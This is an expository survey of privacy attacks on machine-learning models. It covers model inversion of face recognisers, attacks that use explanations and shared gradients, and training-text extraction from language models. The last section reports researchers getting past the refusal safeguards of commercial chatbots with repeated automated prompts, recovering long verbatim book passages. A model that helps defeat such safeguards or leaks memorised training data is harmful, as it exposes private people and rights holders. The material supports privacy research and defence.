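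Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analyse such attacks in terms of overfitting, which is how much better a model fits its training examples than new ones, and influence, which is how much a change in one input changes the output. A developer can reduce overfitting, but an accurate dosing model has to give the gene some influence, so better training might remove the 3 points and leave the 19.

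Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy. A training procedure $K$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[K(D_2) \in S].$$

Adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at most 148 at $\varepsilon = 5$.

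When $\varepsilon$ was 1 or less, the attack on VKORC1 did no better on training patients than on others. It was only about 5 points better than guessing, presumably because the added noise had also blurred the relation between gene and dose that doctors need. In simulated clinical trials, models with $\varepsilon$ of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary fixed-dose treatment.

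A differentially private version of the whole dataset revealed more about VKORC1 than the differentially private model did at the same $\varepsilon$. A developer therefore can't assume that publishing a synthetic dataset is safer than publishing a model.

A correct guess can harm a patient whether or not their record was in the training data. *Knowledge, Attitude, and Perceptions of Pharmacists and Pharmacy Students towards Pharmacogenomics*, a survey in Zimbabwe, found that 92% of respondents worried that employers and insurers might use such genetic data to discriminate. This is evidence of fear, not of actual cases, and guesses that are wrong 42% of the time would be of little use to an insurer.

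The objection therefore matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether anyone is at risk. Deleting a patient's record addresses only the part of the attack that depends on that record having been in the training data. The remaining risk comes from publishing an accurate model, and a developer can reduce it only by making the model less informative or restricting who can use it. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly.

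### Searching for a face

A genotype has a few possible values, so an attacker can try them all. Even a grayscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, and nobody can list every combination. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart turned the problem into a search instead. As *SoK* (2025), a study of ten reconstruction attacks, describes it, the attacker starts with some initial image and repeatedly adjusts it so that the classifier gives a higher probability $p_y$ to the target person $y$:

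$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial \ln p_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

The attacker reconstructs an image by running the training calculation with the weights fixed and changing the image $x$ instead. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to $x$ exactly.

For the simplest recogniser, with a single layer of weights $w_j$ for each person $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial x} = w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j,$$

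so every step adds the target's weights and subtracts an average of everyone's. Take a toy recogniser that distinguishes Anna from Ben by two pixels, with weights (2, 1) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben. On a blank image each has probability 0.5, and the gradient for Anna is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The search brightens the first pixel and never touches the second, whatever Anna's photographs contain there, because the second pixel doesn't help to tell her from Ben. The attack finds what distinguishes a person from the others in the training set. It can't find what they all share.

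Fang and colleagues note that the 2015 attack worked on grayscale images and shallow networks. In that setting, human judges could often match a reconstructed face to a photograph of the right person. The matching task tested only likeness, so a correct match doesn't mean the attack recovered any of the training photographs.

The same search does much worse against deep networks trained on colour photographs. A colour image has many more values to adjust, and many combinations of them score highly for the target person but look like noise to a human.

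### Adding an image generator

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, got around this by restricting the search to images that look realistic. Attacks of this type, which researchers call generative model inversion, go through four steps:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data, in this case faces from the web.
2. They train a generative adversarial network on it. This consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. The two improve against each other until most of the generator's images pass for faces. The list of numbers is the latent vector, and all possible lists together form the latent space.
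3. They pick a person whom the target classifier recognises and search the latent space for a vector whose image gets a high score for that person.
4. They repeat the search from many starting points and select among the candidates.

The third step solves

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; -\ln p_y\big(G(z)\big) + \lambda R(z),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $z$ the latent vector and $R$ a penalty for images that look unrealistic. A latent vector usually has a few hundred entries, so the search space is far smaller than the space of pixels. To compute the gradient for $z$, the attacker multiplies the generator's gradient by the classifier's. They own the generator, so the classifier's weights are the only thing they need from the developer. Attackers without the weights can estimate the gradient or search in other ways.

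The fourth step matters because a search against one classifier can find images that score highly only because of its quirks. One remedy is to crop or distort each candidate at random and keep those whose scores stay high. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), by Struppek and colleagues, used such a selection step and also removed much of the work in the second step. Earlier attackers tailored a generator to each target, but this attack can use one public, ready-made generator against many classifiers. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, lists pre-trained generators among the general ways to strengthen an inversion.

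Zhang, Jia and colleagues reported high success rates against deep networks, where earlier attacks had succeeded only on simple models. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so an attacker could probably produce better images now. Reported success rates can be too high or too low, because the second classifier that usually judges whether a reconstruction shows the right person can make mistakes.

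### Accuracy, overfitting and privacy

In the same paper, Zhang, Jia and colleagues prove that more predictive models are more vulnerable to inversion, because a highly predictive model has captured a strong link between features and labels, which an inverter exploits. This seems to contradict Shmatikov, who argues that privacy and usefulness are for once not in conflict, because overfitting damages both.

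Both can be right because they measure different things. Shmatikov's gap is between members of the training set and other people, and it shrinks as overfitting does. The 19 points in the warfarin study correspond to the link between features and labels, which is stronger in a more accurate model. This second kind of exposure is worse for a face recogniser than for the dosing model because the label is a person. McSherry's objection is also somewhat weaker for a face recogniser. The warfarin model reveals nearly as much about strangers as about training patients, but a face recogniser has no class for someone whose photographs the developer never used.

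Zhang, Jia and colleagues also found that standard differential privacy did little to stop their attack. This is probably because it protects one record at a time, and in a face dataset each record is one photograph. If $k$ photographs show the same person, the bound on their combined influence is a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With 20 photographs and $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is about 485 million, which is effectively no guarantee. To protect each person, a developer would have to treat all of that person's photographs as one record, which would require more noise.

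### What the auxiliary data contributes

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, gave generative inversion a probabilistic interpretation, and it has the same form as the warfarin calculation. By Bayes' rule, the images $x$ that an attacker should expect for class $y$ follow

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the image. The generator stands in for $p(x)$, which describes how plausible an image is before considering the classifier's output. It plays the same role as population frequencies did for the genotype.

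A search for the single highest-scoring image ignores most of this distribution. Wang, Fu and colleagues instead look for a whole distribution of images $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The second measures how far $q$ is from plausible images and also penalises producing the same good image repeatedly. On faces and chest X-rays, this approach made the reconstructed images more accurate, realistic and varied.

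The auxiliary data doesn't have to contain anyone from the private training set. Wang, Fu and colleagues require only some structural similarity to the private data, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues say that the public information can be very generic. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes auxiliary data easy to get for faces. It may be much harder to get for an unusual type of medical scan, so a developer who publishes a sample of similar data could supply what the attacker lacks. Some attackers have more specific help, such as a blurred or partly covered picture of the target.

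Published weights can also partly fill this role. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of internal features over the training data. *SoK* describes an attack that uses these stored statistics. An attacker can favour images whose features match them, and so get some guidance about plausible images from the model file itself.

A realistic reconstruction is weaker evidence that the classifier leaked private information when the generator supplied more of the image. If the classifier relies on the shape of someone's eyes and jaw, the generator fills in the skin, hair, lighting and background from other people's photographs. A sharp reconstruction may therefore contain less private information than a blurred one. To find out what the classifier revealed, an evaluator has to compare the reconstruction with what the generator would have produced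 without the classifier.

### A likeness, an average or a photograph

Researchers mean different things by "reconstruction". *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* deals with databases in which each record belongs to one person, and the attacker tries to learn a secret about as many of those people as possible. Zhou and colleagues define the inverter's aim as minimising the distance between the reconstructed data and the real training data. Only an evaluator who has the real data can compute that distance, so an attacker with twenty plausible faces usually can't tell which is closest to a real photograph.

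*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) calls the extraction of training data hard to characterise formally, whereas membership has a precise test. In later slides, Shmatikov illustrates why this matters with an attacker who generates a representative of every class from a model trained with differential privacy. The images look very similar to the training data, and he asks whether privacy is broken. By his own standard, the similarity doesn't show that it is, because a typical member of a class can resemble the training images without being derived from any particular one.

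An attacker may still find a use for a representative that identifies nobody, such as a typical pneumonia X-ray reconstructed from a classifier with one class per diagnosis. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) warns that an attacker could use reconstructed data to train a good surrogate of the model.

In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe recent attacks as reconstructing label-level data, meaning a person's general appearance across all the training images labeled with their name. They distinguish this from what individual images contained, which is the concern of sample-level privacy. The usual measures of success hardly capture sample-level privacy. Suppose the training set has 40 photographs of a woman, and an attack produces 40 images that all resemble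 the same 3 of them. Checking identity with a classifier would give a success rate of 100%, although 37 of the photographs have no close match among the results.

One study introduced the Diversity and Distance Composite Score, which rates how faithfully an attack reconstructs each training sample. By this measure, even the most advanced attack tested failed to reconstruct many of the samples faithfully.

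| Result | What it reveals | What the studies show |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable person | How someone in the training set looks | Demonstrated for face recognisers with one class per person |
| A class average | What a typical member of a group looks like | Demonstrated, but it exposes individuals only if the group is very small |
| An actual training image | One photograph, including its pose, clothing and background | Not established by a high identity score; many samples resist |

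This resistance helps someone whose photograph shows more than their face, such as a hospital bed or the inside of a home. It doesn't help someone who wanted to keep their presence in the dataset secret, because a recognisable portrait already reveals that. The resistance also isn't permanent, since Li, Bai and colleagues strengthened existing attacks in the same paper by adapting the attacker's generator, which improved results on both the paper's own measure and older ones.

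Samples also differ in how exposed they are to inversion, and an average over a whole dataset hides this. Li, Bai and colleagues report that their score can identify the most susceptible samples. A developer could use it before release to find the few people whose images an attacker would recover best, and remove those images or retrain the model with stronger protection for them.

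## What scores, explanations, gradients and weights add to reconstruction

If a developer withholds a classifier's weights, an attacker can't compute the exact gradient that guides white-box inversion, but can estimate it from the classifier's answers. The accuracy of the estimate and the number of queries it takes depend on what else the developer returns.

### Labels alone

If a classifier distinguishes 1,000 people and returns only a name, each answer carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) reconstructed recognisable faces from such answers. Their attack, BREP-MI, searches the latent space of a generator trained on public faces. It starts from a generated image that the classifier already gives the target's name. The attacker picks 32 random points at a distance $R$ from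 that image's latent vector $z$ and asks the classifier to name the image at each point. Points that get another name show which directions lead away from the target, so the attacker moves the opposite way:

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n:\ \text{wrong name}} u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the direction of the $n$-th point, $N$ is 32 and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Once the classifier labels all 32 points as the target, the attacker increases the radius $R$ by 30% and repeats the process. The search ends far from the boundary with any other person, where the classifier is usually most confident. In one test, a second classifier recognised the right person in 23% of the images at the smallest radius and 78% at the seventh, which the search reached for nearly all targets.

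Kahla and colleagues reported that BREP-MI takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, counted about 18 million queries for the same attack, or 60,000 for each of the 300 people in the standard test. The stopping rule may explain much of the difference, because BREP-MI stops only after 1,000 rounds of 32 queries, or 32,000 queries, without enlarging the radius. The larger count also includes the search for a starting image, which can take many queries if the generator rarely produces anyone resembling the target.

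Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, LOKT, first copies the classifier. A generator produces artificial faces, the target classifier labels them, and the attacker trains surrogate models on the faces and their labels. The attacker has the surrogates' weights, so can run a white-box attack on them. The artificial faces are important because public photographs include few lookalikes for some of the 1,000 people. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 6% of the time using a surrogate trained on public photographs and 42% using one trained with generated faces. The full version of LOKT uses several surrogates and a stronger white-box attack, and it succeeded about 60% of the time even against two classifiers trained to resist inversion.

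Some developers hide scores to prevent inversion. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, approximated the hidden scores. They used the classifier's error rate to estimate how far records lie from the decision boundary, converted these distances into scores, and trained a model to reconstruct records from those scores.

### What scores save the attacker

An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a change to an image helped, even when the label stays the same. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trained a program to move through the latent space and rewarded it for images with a high score for the target. The reward also depended on how far the target's score exceeded the next highest, so that the image would show what distinguishes this person from others. The attack, RLB-MI, trains for 40,000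 rounds per person and needs about 120,000 queries.

P2I, the attack in *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), needed far fewer queries. It collects the classifier's scores for a large set of public and artificial faces, then trains a second network to turn a list of scores back into a face. To reconstruct a particular person, it takes the faces the classifier most strongly associates with that person and blends their latent vectors, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The attacker can reuse the same scores for every target, so reconstructing 300 people took only 130,000 queries, or about 430 each.

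### The three levels side by side

Liu and colleagues also compared attacks at all three levels of access on the same kind of classifier, a ResNet-152 network trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA collection. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigned to the right person. The attacker's public faces come from other people in CelebA in one column and from FFHQ, a more varied collection, in the other.

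| Access | Attack | Public faces from CelebA | Public faces from FFHQ | Queries per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GMI (2019) | 30% | 15% | None |
| Weights | KED-MI (2021) | 77% | 47% | None |
| Weights | PLG-MI (2023) | 100% | 97% | None |
| Scores | MIRROR (2022) | 57% | 24% | 6,200 |
| Scores | RLB-MI (2023) | 80% | 39% | 120,000 |
| Scores | P2I (2024) | 87% | 46% | 430 |
| Label only | BREP-MI (2022) | 73% | 38% | 60,000 |
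| Label only | LOKT (2023) | 92% | Not tested | 42,000 |

Each queries-per-person figure is the total for 300 people divided by 300. An attacker who wanted only one face would probably save few queries with LOKT or P2I, because both use most of their queries for preparation that serves all the targets.

Weights helped most when the attacker's public faces were less like the private ones. The best white-box attack lost only 3 percentage points in the FFHQ test, while the best score-based attack fell from 87% to 46%. The two columns come from separate experiments, so comparisons within a column are safer than those between columns. Nguyen and colleagues tested LOKT with FFHQ on a different network, where it succeeded 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues report 94% for PLG-MI on the same type of network.

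With CelebA faces, LOKT did better than every attack that used scores. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run LOKT on the labels, so the score-based attacks weren't making full use of the information they had. The older white-box attacks were also weak, which is why papers from 2022 and 2023 could report that labels or scores worked about as well as weights. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), those papers compared their attacks only with early white-box methods on low-resolution images, and recent high-resolution white-box attacks would probably do better.

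The images in the table are only 64 pixels wide. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled the width, which also required them to train a new classifier, LOKT succeeded 71% of the time and BREP-MI 50%. Liu and colleagues report exactly the same figures as Han and colleagues for most of the older attacks. They probably reused Han and colleagues' figures, so the match is not independent confirmation.

### Rounding, short lists and smoothing

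A developer can round the scores or return only the few highest instead of disclosing them all in full. Suppose an attacker changes an image and the target's score rises from 0.02% to 0.3%. Full scores would show this fifteenfold increase, but scores rounded to whole percentages would be zero both times, and a list of the top five names would probably omit the target. If the score later rises from 60% to 75%, both the rounded scores and the top-five list would show the change. Coarse scores therefore mainly hide progress early in a search, and an attacker can skip that stage by starting from an image that the model already labels with the target's name.

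Liu and colleagues' results suggest that P2I depends heavily on the small scores. When they gave its second network a list with 100% for the target and zero for everyone else, it succeeded at most 2% of the time on three datasets, compared with 49% to 82% for the full method. This comparison probably overstates how much rounding the scores would reduce the attack's success, because the network had learned from full scores and the full method also blends several faces. An attacker who expected rounded scores could train the network on them.

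Coarse scores still reveal the label, so they can't protect better than returning the label alone, which leaves an attacker with a 92% success rate in the table. The main benefit is that the attacker has to send about a hundred times as many queries as P2I needs, which makes a query limit more useful. When Liu and colleagues restricted LOKT's queries, its success rate fell from 92% to 49%. Rounding scores helps much less if the developer allows unlimited queries.

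*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence, which adds random noise to many copies of each submitted image and returns a label based on the classifier's answers to all of them. Small changes to the image then rarely change the label, so an attacker who submits slightly altered images learns little. Against a label-only attack on a face classifier, this cut the success rate from 73% to 4%. At another setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the classifier was still 98.4% accurate. Differentially private training had to lower accuracy to 61.7% to give similar protection. The defence requires extra computation on every query.

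The 4% result may not hold for LOKT, which begins by training a copy of the classifier. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing doesn't stop an attacker from doing that. Smoothing also works only on a service that the developer controls, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the classifier without it.

### What only the weights provide

An attacker who has the weights can compute exact gradients, read the stored normalisation statistics and, without the developer noticing, make as many attempts as their own computers can run. Hintersdorf and colleagues add that the attacker can see how every layer responds to an input, which makes membership inference easier.

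Most attackers with the weights still need public data that resembles the private data. In *TLDR*, Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026) reconstruct images from a trained classifier without any auxiliary data, ready-made generator or record of the training process. Earlier attacks under these conditions worked only on simple two-class networks trained on small datasets. *TLDR* extends them to several network designs, more classes and larger datasets. If this result holds up, a developer can't assume their data is safe just because an attacker couldn't find anything similar.

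Suhail and colleagues call their reconstructions "training-like" and measure them by structural similarity, which compares patterns of light and dark in two images. Two images can score high because they share a similar background, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the reconstruction reveals anything private. The results are good evidence that weights alone can produce images close to the training data, but weaker evidence that an attacker could identify a person from those images.

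Published weights also let outsiders investigate the developer. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that people can use privacy attacks to show that a company trained on their data without permission. They cite Getty Images, which accused Stability AI of using its photographs without a licence. A developer who withholds the weights to protect people in the training data also makes it harder for them to find out that their data was used.

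### Explanations

Some explanations reveal almost as much as the weights. For an image classifier, the simplest explanation is the gradient with respect to the image, which a white-box attacker computes from the weights to reconstruct training data. If a service returns this gradient in full, an attacker can run much the same search by querying the service. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, each explanation contains 12,288 numbers.

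Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They argue that the term "black-box" hides how much a service reveals when it returns explanations. In one study they describe, attackers needed 10 gradient explanations to copy a handwritten-digit classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when they used labels. This attack extracted the model, which can be a first step towards inverting it.

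#### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can also support membership inference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how much an explanation $\phi$ varies across the $n$ features of a record:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

The attacker classifies the record as training data if this value is below a threshold. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to a training example have little effect on the model's answer, and the numbers in its explanation are small. A record near the boundary gets larger and more variable numbers. The attack works even if the service returns only a label and an explanation.

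How strongly variance is linked to membership depends on the data. In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found no link when records had few features. The link grew as they added features, then weakened when there were so many that the model failed to learn. Explanations that average over many noisy copies of the input leaked less, but the researchers warn that such explanations may describe the model less faithfully.

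A much worse leak comes from services that explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. Unlike a reconstructed face, these records are exact copies, so the attacker doesn't have to infer anything. Random queries soon stop returning new records because a few unusual ones influence most decisions. Shokri and colleagues therefore designed queries to avoid records they had already seen, and they recovered almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

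#### Reconstructing the user's query

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish between attacks that reconstruct a training record and attacks that reconstruct the record a user submitted. The second kind can harm someone whose data the developer never used for training.

In one attack, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the original image from a prediction and its explanation. A heat map showing which parts of a photograph affected the prediction preserves much of the photograph's layout, so the reconstructions were better than those from the prediction alone. Giving the network heat maps for several classes improved them further. The attacker might get the heat map from a data breach or from a user who shared it.

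For some models, a table of numbers is enough to recover the query exactly. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. For a linear model whose features are independent, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_i$ its average. Suppose a credit model gives income a weight of 0.02 per thousand dollars and the average income is $50,000. If a customer's report shows a Shapley value of 0.4 for income, the customer earns $70,000. Commercial services usually return approximate values for more complicated models, so reconstruction is less exact. Even so, Oksuz and colleagues report successful attacks on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

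Differentially private training doesn't prevent this, because it protects the training records and the customer's record may not be one of them. Limiting queries doesn't help much either if the attacker has obtained someone else's report. The developer would have to treat stored explanations as personal data and control who can read them.

#### How much explanations add

Many studies introduce a new attack and add explanations at the same time, so it isn't clear which improved the results. Oksuz and colleagues recommend running the same attack with and without the explanation. In one study of brain-wave data that did so, membership inference was 58% accurate without explanations and 77% accurate when the service also returned counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs that would have received a different answer. In other studies, attacks that used counterfactuals were barely better than guessing.

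Protecting a model's scores doesn't necessarily stop attacks that also use its explanations. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test of MemGuard, which adds noise to scores to prevent membership inference. Attackers who also had explanations still ranked a random training record above a random outside record about 87% to 89% of the time. Altering the explanations can work better. In another study, removing or blurring parts of them cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced their usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. That study didn't test reconstruction, so a developer can't assume the same protection against it.

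Turning explanations off may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' attack also improved when the service returned none, because the attackers trained a surrogate model and used it to generate explanations.

### Gradients shared during training

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each hospital, for example, computes a gradient on its own patients' records and sends it to a central server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. The server never receives the records, but it may be able to calculate them. Suppose the model's first layer multiplies a record $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a list of numbers $b$. For row $i$ of the table, the gradients are

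$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \delta_i x \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ measures how strongly that row's output affects the loss. Unless $\delta_i$ is zero, the server can divide the first by the second and get the exact record. If the gradients are (1.5, 0.5) and 0.5, the record is (3, 1). This calculation needs no auxiliary data and no search.

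Hospitals normally send a gradient averaged over a batch of records, so the same division gives a weighted average of the batch. If the records (3, 1) and (5, 9) have equal weight, the server gets (4, 5), which belongs to neither patient. Larger batches usually make individual records harder to separate, but if only one record contributes to a row, the division still recovers that record exactly.

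For deeper networks, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) uses a search in which the attacker starts with a random image and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts both until their gradient matches the one the participant sent. Geiping and colleagues later matched the directions of the two gradients, using the same cosine measure as the gradient-matching poison attack. In 2021, Huang and colleagues found that some of the strongest attacks assumed the attacker knew the private batch's labels and normalisation statistics, and worked much worse without that information. A sharp reconstruction from a small batch is therefore poor evidence of what a server could recover in ordinary use.

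Defences for finished classifiers may not protect shared gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* leaves this question open for the properties it studies.

### Successive versions and deleted records

A developer who publishes two versions of a model may reveal what changed in the data between them. The simplest case is a model that stores an average, as the nearest-centroid classifier does. If the average age of ten patients is 52, and it falls to 50 after the developer deletes one patient's record, the deleted age is

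$$10 \times 52 - 9 \times 50 = 70.$$

Neither version reveals this age by itself. Rounding helps hide it because the subtraction magnifies small errors. If the developer had rounded both averages to whole years, the true age could be anywhere from about 60 to 80.

With a neural network, the difference between two sets of weights can reveal a gradient. If the developer updates the model with a single training step, then

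$$w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} = -\eta\, g,$$

so anyone with both versions and the step size $\eta$ can calculate the gradient $g$ on the new data and try to invert it as a federated server would. After thousands of steps, the difference combines many gradients from many batches and is much harder to interpret. If the developer retrains from scratch, the random starting weights and the order of the data also change the result, so the difference no longer isolates the new or deleted records.

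An attacker may not need the weights. Han and colleagues describe an attack by Salem and others that recovers information about newly added data by comparing a model's outputs before and after an update. Han and colleagues think what the attack requires is difficult to obtain. That may be true when a service replaces its old model without notice, but not when a developer keeps every version available for download.

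This creates a problem for machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. The corrected model protects the person who requested the deletion from people who see only that version. But anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, which may reveal more about the deleted record than the old model did alone. A developer can reduce this risk by combining many deletions and additions in one release, but the person then waits longer for the correction.

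### What each item adds

The evidence in this table covers classifiers and models trained on shared gradients. The log probabilities that language models return raise separate problems.

| Item disclosed | What it adds for an attacker | Strength of evidence | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Enough to search for a likeness or train a surrogate | Strong for small face images; usually tens of thousands of queries per person | The service stops being useful |
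| Full scores | Far fewer queries; feedback when the label doesn't change | Strong for the saving in queries; weak for better final images | Users can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one |
| Small differences in scores, lost by rounding or listing only the top few | Guidance early in a search | Mostly reasoning from how the attacks work | Low for most users; researchers lose detail |
| Gradient explanations | Nearly white-box search; signs of membership | Strong for copying models; varies by dataset for membership | Users and auditors find it harder to question a decision |
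| Training records shown as explanations | Exact copies of private records | Strong for data with many features | Low if another kind of explanation will do |
| Stored explanations of users' queries | The user's own record | Exact for simple linear models; approximate for others | Low, since the user can still receive the explanation |
| Weights | Exact gradients, unlimited attempts, less dependence on similar public data | Strong for faces; early for attacks without public data | Outsiders can't run, adapt or fully inspect the model |
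| Individual gradients during training | Sometimes an exact record | Exact for one record and a suitable layer; weaker for large batches | The server needs another way to combine updates |
| Successive versions | Information about added or deleted records | Exact for simple averages; limited for large retrained networks | Outsiders can't compare versions or reproduce earlier results |

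## Recovering training text from language models

An attacker who inverts a face recogniser has to search for an image, because the recogniser returns only a name or a list of scores. A language model returns text, and its developer has trained it to give high probabilities to its training text, so an attacker can look for that text by having the model generate more. This is called training-data extraction, and it is the language-model counterpart of inversion. The search used on images doesn't transfer easily to text, because it relies on small changes to pixel values and words can't be changed by small amounts.

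Extraction works only on text that the model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) defines training data as memorised if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, including ways that don't involve generating text. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised the text.

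Researchers first looked for individual training examples. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had language models generate text and checked it for training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training text, in one case more than 4,000 characters. They didn't know what ChatGPT was trained on, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text that was probably in its training data. More recently, researchers have studied how much of a particular work an attacker can recover.

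### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

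Even a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce all 50 tokens of a passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the probability of the model reproducing it, $p_z$, was at least 0.1%, or about one attempt in a thousand. With the weights, they could calculate $p_z$ in one run of the model, without generating any text.

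The table gives the share of each book that lies within passages at or above three higher probabilities.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
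| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, but it had memorised a few books almost completely. A developer who reports only an average can therefore miss the most exposed works.

Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the first few words. The model continued from its own output, with some help at chapter breaks, and produced a nearly exact copy. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match.

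Coincidence is very unlikely to explain an extractable passage. In a novel published after the model's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of $10^{-13}$%. However, an extractable passage doesn't prove that the whole book was in the training data. Phi-4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, had memorised some famous quotations that appear in many places online.

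Meta can't add a filter to copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. The Hugging Face website recorded about 105,000 downloads of the 70B model in May 2025 alone. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may itself count as a copy of it under US law, in which case publishing the model's weights could mean distributing the book.

### Books in commercial chatbots

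Commercial developers can train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards were enough to prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, they attacked four commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, without access to log probabilities. They gave the model a short opening from each book and then asked it to continue the text.

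They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order in long matching passages:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{words in matching passages of at least 100 words}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

Small gaps within a passage were allowed, but the missing words didn't count. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Resisted the first request | Recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the long run |
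|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 automated attempts to get around refusals in Claude and 5,179 in GPT-4.1. They warn against using the results to rank the models, because each one comes from a single run with settings adjusted to that model.

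GPT-4.1's low recall partly reflects its refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but when Ahmed and colleagues started again from the opening of each chapter and retried requests it had refused, they extracted more memorised text, which the safeguards had hidden but not removed.

The *Harry Potter* results are also unusually high. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments on copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. They recovered nearly all of four books from Claude, including two still in copyright. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

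Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers don't claim their report was the reason. When they checked again on 9 December, the attack still worked on some of the systems.

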